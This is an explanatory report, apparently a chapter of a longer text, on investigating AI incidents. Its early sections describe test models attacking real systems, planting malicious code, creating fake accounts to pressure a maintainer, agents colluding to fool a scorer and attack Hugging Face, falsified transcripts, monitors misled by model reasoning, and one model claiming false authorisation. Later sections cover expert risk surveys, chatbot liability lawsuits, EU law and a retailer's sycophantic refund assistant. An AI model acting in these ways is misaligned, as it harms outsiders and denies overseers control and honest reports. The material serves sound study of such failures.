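Rerunning a transcript with a different model is a crude test of the training condition, because two models differ in many ways. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 always did. At the key moment in the internal model's transcript, however, Opus 5 almost never held back. Anthropic did not report any reruns that removed the statement that there was no internet access, so that statement's effect remains unclear.

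### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had apparently attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the exercise, and the remedy was to fix the test environment. This diagnosis relied heavily on the models' written reasoning.

By September, Anthropic no longer accepted that reasoning at face value. Its researchers showed a separate copy of Mythos 5 each piece of information that the model had received from outside computers, without the rest of the transcript. The copy judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be likely signs of real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about its situation led it to a more convenient reading. Anthropic now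 calls this biased reasoning. It also names a second fault, recklessness, which is a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

The new diagnosis adds to the old one. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended, but then nobody would have learned how the models behaved with internet access.

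This kind of behaviour can occur without a configuration mistake. In a separate incident in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given the model internet access. The model also created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) treats the security of its test environment and the model's alignment (whether it reliably acts as intended) as separate contributors to the incident.

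### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic found no single cause in training for the biased reasoning. Mild forms of it appeared in about 2 to 3 per cent of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, such as an argument that the tests would not check a rule the model was breaking. The rate fell during training, which suggests that the rewards were not directly reinforcing it.

In about one episode in 4,000, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website was simulated. In training, the website was in fact simulated. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. It also suspects that reward hacking learned in flawed training tasks contributed to the differences between models.

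Anthropic's decision to leave out some training tasks does look like a contributing cause. The tasks were deliberately impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without, and chose the second, which employees found much more usable. The company had also worried that the tasks made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

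The best evidence for this comes from a later experiment, in which Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with more tasks of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the released model. The experiment is close to rerunning the training with one condition changed. But it measured the model's reasoning in simulated tests, so it can't show that the extra tasks would have prevented the incident.

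### Repeating the behaviour in simulation

Seven runs are too few to show how often a model behaves this way. Anthropic therefore built simulated exercises in which the only solution lay outside the stated limits. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took such an action in 82 per cent of them, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

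The newer models are an improvement on Mythos 5, as Anthropic says, but the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21 and 22 per cent. The results therefore show that Mythos 5 was unusually bad more clearly than they show steady progress. Because these exercises stated which systems were in bounds, the lack of stated limits in the original prompts can't fully explain Mythos 5's conduct.

The rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the software running the exercises actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. Harmful runs are also hard to interpret in any simulation of this kind. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that its surroundings were fake in some way. A model that attacks only when it correctly concludes that nobody can be hurt is less worrying than one that invents that conclusion, and the harmful runs contain an unknown mixture of the two.

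AISI's researchers investigated the model's behaviour in their own incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). In simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that it is in one. This seems right, because the models often had poor grounds for concluding that they were in a simulation.

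### Stated reasons and outside investigators

A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions, and in 27 per cent when the researchers described the answer as a private note. In 75 per cent of its answers, Opus 4.7 said it was authorised to enter the real company's system. When the researchers then asked who had authorised it, it said every time that nobody had.

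Such accounts can also mislead software that looks for misconduct. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, apparently because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. But the same monitor caught the internal model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing, so removing the reasoning is not always better. An investigator should read the actions first without the model's explanations and then with them.

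The researchers also used tools designed to read a model's internal activity. The readings weakly suggested that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but such readings can be false, and Anthropic calls the results inconclusive.

Anthropic investigated its own models, used its own models for much of the grading, and has a commercial interest in the outcome. However, it published embarrassing findings, including the training decision it regrets, and released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study. It also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. As of November 23, 2026, METR's list of updates did not include a report on the four incidents, although that list is incomplete.

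Outside investigators still depend on the company for access. The Anthropic agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about an incident at OpenAI, had narrower terms. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact any non-public information. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the investigators could not trace the incident back that far.

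### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident is harder to trace because so many agents took part. In July 2026, OpenAI was running hacking exercises, many of which happened to be impossible to solve in the permitted way. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another discovered they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Asking whether the attack would have happened without a particular agent is of little use, because another agent could often have taken its place. It is more useful to ask this about conditions the agents shared, such as the impossible tasks and the package store. The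 records were also less trustworthy than Anthropic's. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded commands or results, though only in small tests as far as METR could tell. The transcripts were so long that METR had AI agents do most of the reading, using one of the models involved in the attack.

### Common errors

Investigators often stop at the first cause whose removal would have prevented the harm. Anthropic's July diagnosis came close to doing this. The open internet connection was a real cause that was easy to understand and quick to fix. The company had also wanted to disclose the incidents soon, which justified publishing early but not ending the investigation. A preliminary report can avoid this mistake by listing the conditions that nobody has tested yet.

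Blaming only the last person to act misses earlier causes, even though that person could have stopped the harm. At the retailer, the approver accepted the coffee machine refund without opening the delivery record, but the approver's managers had set up a process that made careful reading unlikely. The last to act can also be a model. The early version of Opus 4.6 entered a stranger's computer after first trying to quit, and blaming the model alone would leave the broken exit in place for the next one.

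A third error is to treat a fixed bug as the whole explanation. If the incident doesn't recur after the repair, the bug was necessary for the harm, but the other conditions may remain and contribute to another incident. For example, isolating Anthropic's tests from the internet would not have changed how Mythos 5 behaved at AISI, where the connection was deliberate.

The retailer could make the same mistake. Once its payment software checks every claim against the delivery record, the assistant can no longer refund a coffee machine that arrived. But it still tends to give in to angry customers, and would do so again if a manager let it issue gift vouchers, which have no delivery record to check. The employee therefore keeps that tendency on the list after the repair and writes the date of the coffee machine refund beside every entry that contributed to it.

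## Ranking the sources and deciding who should act

The employee's list now has eight entries, and the retailer can't deal with all of them at once. Evidence about which sources of AI risk do the most harm comes mainly from counts of past incidents and surveys of experts. The employee can use these to find overlooked risks, but not to decide what the retailer should fix first.

### Counts of past incidents

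Databases such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on press reports. Sorting their cases by cause or intent produces something that looks like a ranking, but journalists cover some kinds of harm far more often than others. Suppose they report half of all deaths linked to chatbots but only one in 10,000 payment errors. Ten entries of each kind would then represent very different numbers of events:

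Deaths: 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20

Payment errors: 10 ÷ 0.0001 = 100,000

Incident counts probably understate training as a source of risk, because a reporter can often find out what a user typed and what the product let them do, but almost never what the model's training rewarded.

Companies also know of incidents that nobody else does. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state's attorney general alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, people who compile public reports cannot classify many of these cases. Even a company with all the records can miss some, as Anthropic did when its first search found only three of its four incidents.

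A database also needs a rule for what counts as one incident. The sexualised images that Grok posted could count as one incident or 1.8 million, which would make deliberate misuse look either rare or extremely common.

### A survey of 272 experts

Experts can also judge harms that have not happened yet. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

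The researchers took 24 categories of risk from the AI Risk Repository. For each category they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and once on the assumption that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions. These five categories had the highest average severity:

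| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

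The order means very little, because only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. The ranking also depends on the measure. AI misalignment is not in the top five by severity, but experts gave it about a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe, higher than their figure for false information. Overreliance and unsafe use, the category closest to careless use, came 20th by severity but eighth when all the experts named their three greatest concerns.

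Experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as real frequencies. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Some participants had nominated themselves, and these volunteers may be unusually worried. The threshold for catastrophe is also uneven, since $100 billion is less than a thousandth of annual world output.

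The categories also mix sources of risk, such as competition between developers, with results that are closer to harms, such as false information. The survey did not cover which precautions would work or what they would cost, so a severe risk that nobody knows how to reduce would rank above a moderate one that a company could remove immediately.

The experts largely agreed on who carries most responsibility. For nearly every category, they gave a median of 4 or 5 out of 5 both to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Medians for members of the public were mostly 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. They agreed less about actors in the middle of the scale.

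These ratings combine whether an actor ought to act, whether it can, and whether it helped cause the harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask about these separately. The differences matter when deciding what to do next. The retailer caused its own refund problem and can fix it. It would worsen the assistant's tendency to please if it fine-tuned on satisfaction scores, but it could never remove that tendency.

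### A rule for choosing what to fix

A more practical way to rank the sources is to ask who can remove each one, what they would have to give up to do so, and whether the fix would still work if all the other sources stayed as they are.

The third question is easy to forget, but the incident in which Replit's agent deleted a live database shows why it matters. Closer supervision and better training would each sometimes fail, but denying the agent access to the database works even if the user is careless and the agent disobeys.

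The cost of fixing a problem depends on who fixes it. Suppose 10,000 companies rent a model that gives in to insistent customers. If each spends $3,000 on a workaround, they spend $30 million in total. If the provider could remove the tendency for $5 million, it should do so, even though each company could afford its own workaround. Lawyers and economists call the party in the provider's position the "cheapest cost avoider".

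That party may have no reason to act. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer who slows down to invest in safety pays the whole cost, while other people get most of the benefit. The rule identifies who should act, but a contract, a regulator or a court may have to make them act.

### Where most of the defence should be

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of a model, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on its context. A request for a persuasive email to a company's staff could come from the personnel department or from a fraudster who may later add a link to a fake login page, and the model has no way to distinguish the two. They would therefore put most of the defence downstream, such as in email filters, web browsers and organisations' own checks. The retailer's problem fits this view well, because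 an honest claim and a false one can use identical words and only the delivery record shows which is which.

The argument is much weaker for a consumer chatbot in a private conversation, where the provider may have more of the context than anyone else. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, are suing OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company's defence is that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death. The company also said he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used the chatbot. A court may accept that defence, but if ChatGPT referred him to help that often, the conversation had repeatedly contained signs of danger that no school or email filter could detect.

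Lawyers for bereaved families hold the companies that design these products responsible. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) describes the central question as whether the model behind Character.AI is a defective product that causes foreseeable harm to young people, which the companies had a legal duty to prevent. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* includes claims of negligence and strict product liability. Under strict product liability, the family doesn't have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, as it does for negligence, but it must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

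The difficulty with this position is deciding what a provider could have foreseen. In Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI answers that it had no way of knowing about the plan and was not obliged to alert anyone. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users was planning violence, a detector that caught 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of everyone else would produce:

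Correct alarms: 500 × 0.99 = 495

False alarms: 500 million × 0.001 ≈ 500,000

OpenAI could foresee that some of its users would plan crimes, but with these figures only about one alarm in 1,000 would be correct. A court that treated such general foresight as enough for liability could make providers pay for almost any crime in which someone had used a chatbot. Providers would probably respond by refusing far more requests.

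The case for the provider acting is stronger when someone has warned it about a particular person. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman who says she reported a user for abuse. She alleges that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked until a hearing the next month. The order was temporary and was not a finding that ChatGPT was defective.

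Many of the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues would start with the developers who train the most capable models. "I cannot overstate how much more responsible the 'upstream' actors are," one wrote. Saeri and colleagues argue that for the most severe harms, deployers or users would act too late or on too small a scale. Some of the evidence about training supports this. When Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder to stay within bounds lost much of its effect within three turns, and a deployer has few stronger means of changing how a model behaves.

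But Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 do not fit this view well, because xAI dealt with them by removing instructions and did not have to retrain the model. Training also cannot provide the retailer's assistant with information about whether a parcel arrived.

The party with the information and control differs from case to case, so none of these positions is convincing as a general rule. Starting with training makes most sense for dangerous capabilities and for agents that act with little supervision. For fraud against a shop, it would mostly mean waiting for someone else to solve a problem the shop can solve itself.

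### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks to society as a whole, including their sources. Providers can show that they comply in several ways, one of which is to follow the Code of Practice, which lists capabilities, propensities and affordances. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind every such provider. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

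The EU's new Product Liability Directive is closer to the families' position. It makes clear that software, including software people use over the internet, is a product, and it covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. People can claim compensation for injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but they normally have to prove a defect and its link to the harm. If technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove, courts must presume it once the claimant has shown it is likely. Courts may still have to decide whether a chatbot launched years ago but updated every few weeks counts as a new product.

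The directive would not help the retailer, because it compensates individuals rather than companies, and the retailer has lost only money.

Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has also banned apps that undress people in photos. The Act's prohibitions apply to supplying a system as well as using one, so the ban does not depend on catching each user. That seems right, given how much the product's settings mattered for the Grok images.

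### Whether a chatbot is a product

American courts are deciding the same question case by case. The answer matters because strict liability generally applies to products but not services, and AI companies usually describe their chatbots as services, platforms or tools.

The most important ruling so far came in May 2025, in a suit over the suicide of Sewell Setzer, a teenager who had used Character.AI. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Judge Conway's decision that the app is a product for claims about its defects, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Failing to check users' ages would count as a defect, while what a character wrote about suicide would seem to count as an idea or expression. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution.

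This distinction is hard to apply to a generative system. Flattery consists of words, but the tendency to flatter can come from a reward signal or a line in the system prompt, both of which are design choices. A court could reasonably place flattery on either side of the distinction.

The judge made no finding that the app was defective or caused the death, because a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early victories of this kind may give plaintiffs "false hope", but he also thinks such suits could conceivably destroy the AI industry. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that Character.AI has since settled and that courts have rejected attempts by chatbot companies to use Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability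 for what other people post.

More than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI by June 2026. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes an order that coordinated twelve of them under the name "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", though the name does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause another suit, over a man who killed his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims in that suit. The ruling did not establish that OpenAI was responsible for the deaths.

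Deployers make it harder to decide who should act. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports a North Carolina couple's allegation that Gemini, used on a school-issued computer, coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning suicide. The couple blame Google's design and release of the product, but schools that issue computers also make choices about what children can use on them.

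A New Jersey bill would treat chatbots as consumer products, and providers could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care or had not supplied the chatbot to the user directly. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that the bill was still in committee in November. It would give companies a strong reason to find defects before release. But it would also make them pay for some harms that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, which is harder to justify when a chatbot also helps many people.

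### The states' suits against OpenAI

State governments can sue AI companies on grounds other than product liability. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten claims, of which only two concern product liability and four allege deceptive or unfair trade practices.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they allege OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. The trials on emotional dependence found that a chatbot's design can increase attachment, which makes part of this allegation plausible, but they do not show what OpenAI intended. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for different ages. Associated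 Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may date from before August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states answer that the current version may be no less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media has said that some of the new protections do not work as intended.

California's suit of November 16 concerns the attack on another company, Hugging Face, by OpenAI's agents during a test. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored signs that agents had escaped in the preceding weeks, and misled the public about its safety. It claims this was unfair competition and a public nuisance. OpenAI had itself disclosed the attack, so the dispute is mainly about what the company knew beforehand and what it told people. No court has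 yet ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI replies that it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and notified the organisations affected. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also quotes OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's four incidents partly support this objection. But a common problem may also be easier to foresee, although Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack.

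California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control once, the total would be:

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

That sum would be trivial for OpenAI, though it could be far larger if the court counted every misled customer. The state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Those remedies would give the company a much better reason to change how it runs tests.

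Existing law may not fit such cases well. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that an agent harms outsiders. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators want both the makers and the users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse. Making both liable would stop each from leaving the problem to the other only if the law also specified which precautions each must take.

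### The retailer's first fix

The retailer's own losses are purely financial, so it can't wait for any of these cases. The employee starts from the worst estimate, 9.6 successful frauds a month, and works out how many would remain after each possible fix, then repeats the calculation for a month in which a popular post increases attempts tenfold.

| Single change | Frauds left per month | With ten times the attempts | Who can make the change |
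|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 96 | |
| Payments wait for a carrier or warehouse record | 0 | 0 | The retailer |
| The filter and the model fail independently | 1.6 | 16 | The retailer, with a different kind of filter |
| The approver becomes attentive | 2.4 | 24 | The customer service manager |
| Half as many of the emails that pass the filter fool the model | 4.8 | 48 | The provider |

The payment rule comes first because it is the only change that still works when everything else fails, and the retailer can make it without asking anyone. The zeros cover only fraud by this route, since staff would still sometimes approve false claims that can't be settled from records. If the average fraudulent refund is $250, the retailer loses $2,400 a month, so a programming job that costs $8,000 would pay for itself in a little over three months. Some honest customers would also wait longer.

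The payments manager gets the job, with a deadline. Until now the list has often named "the retailer" as owner. That was enough to separate the retailer's duties from the provider's, but it would let each manager assume that another was doing the work.

Replacing "keep customers satisfied" in the prompt takes an afternoon, so the employee does it the same day without waiting for the programmers. This change ranks second because it is unreliable by itself. Without that instruction, the assistant still requested the refund in 24 of 50 reruns of the coffee machine case.

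Only the provider can remove the model's tendency to please. The employee sends the provider the 200 test claims and the results, and asks whether it tests for sycophancy with a measure it does not use in training. At the next renewal, the retailer will ask for a contract that requires notice before each model update. A single shop has little influence over a large provider, but the request takes little effort and other customers may be making it too.

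The first fix also changes the value of the others. Before the payment rule, making the filter and the model fail independently would have prevented eight frauds a month. With the rule in place, it would prevent none by this route, so the retailer does not buy a second filter. The employee moves that entry to the bottom of the list, with a note to reconsider it if anyone gives the assistant another way to spend money.
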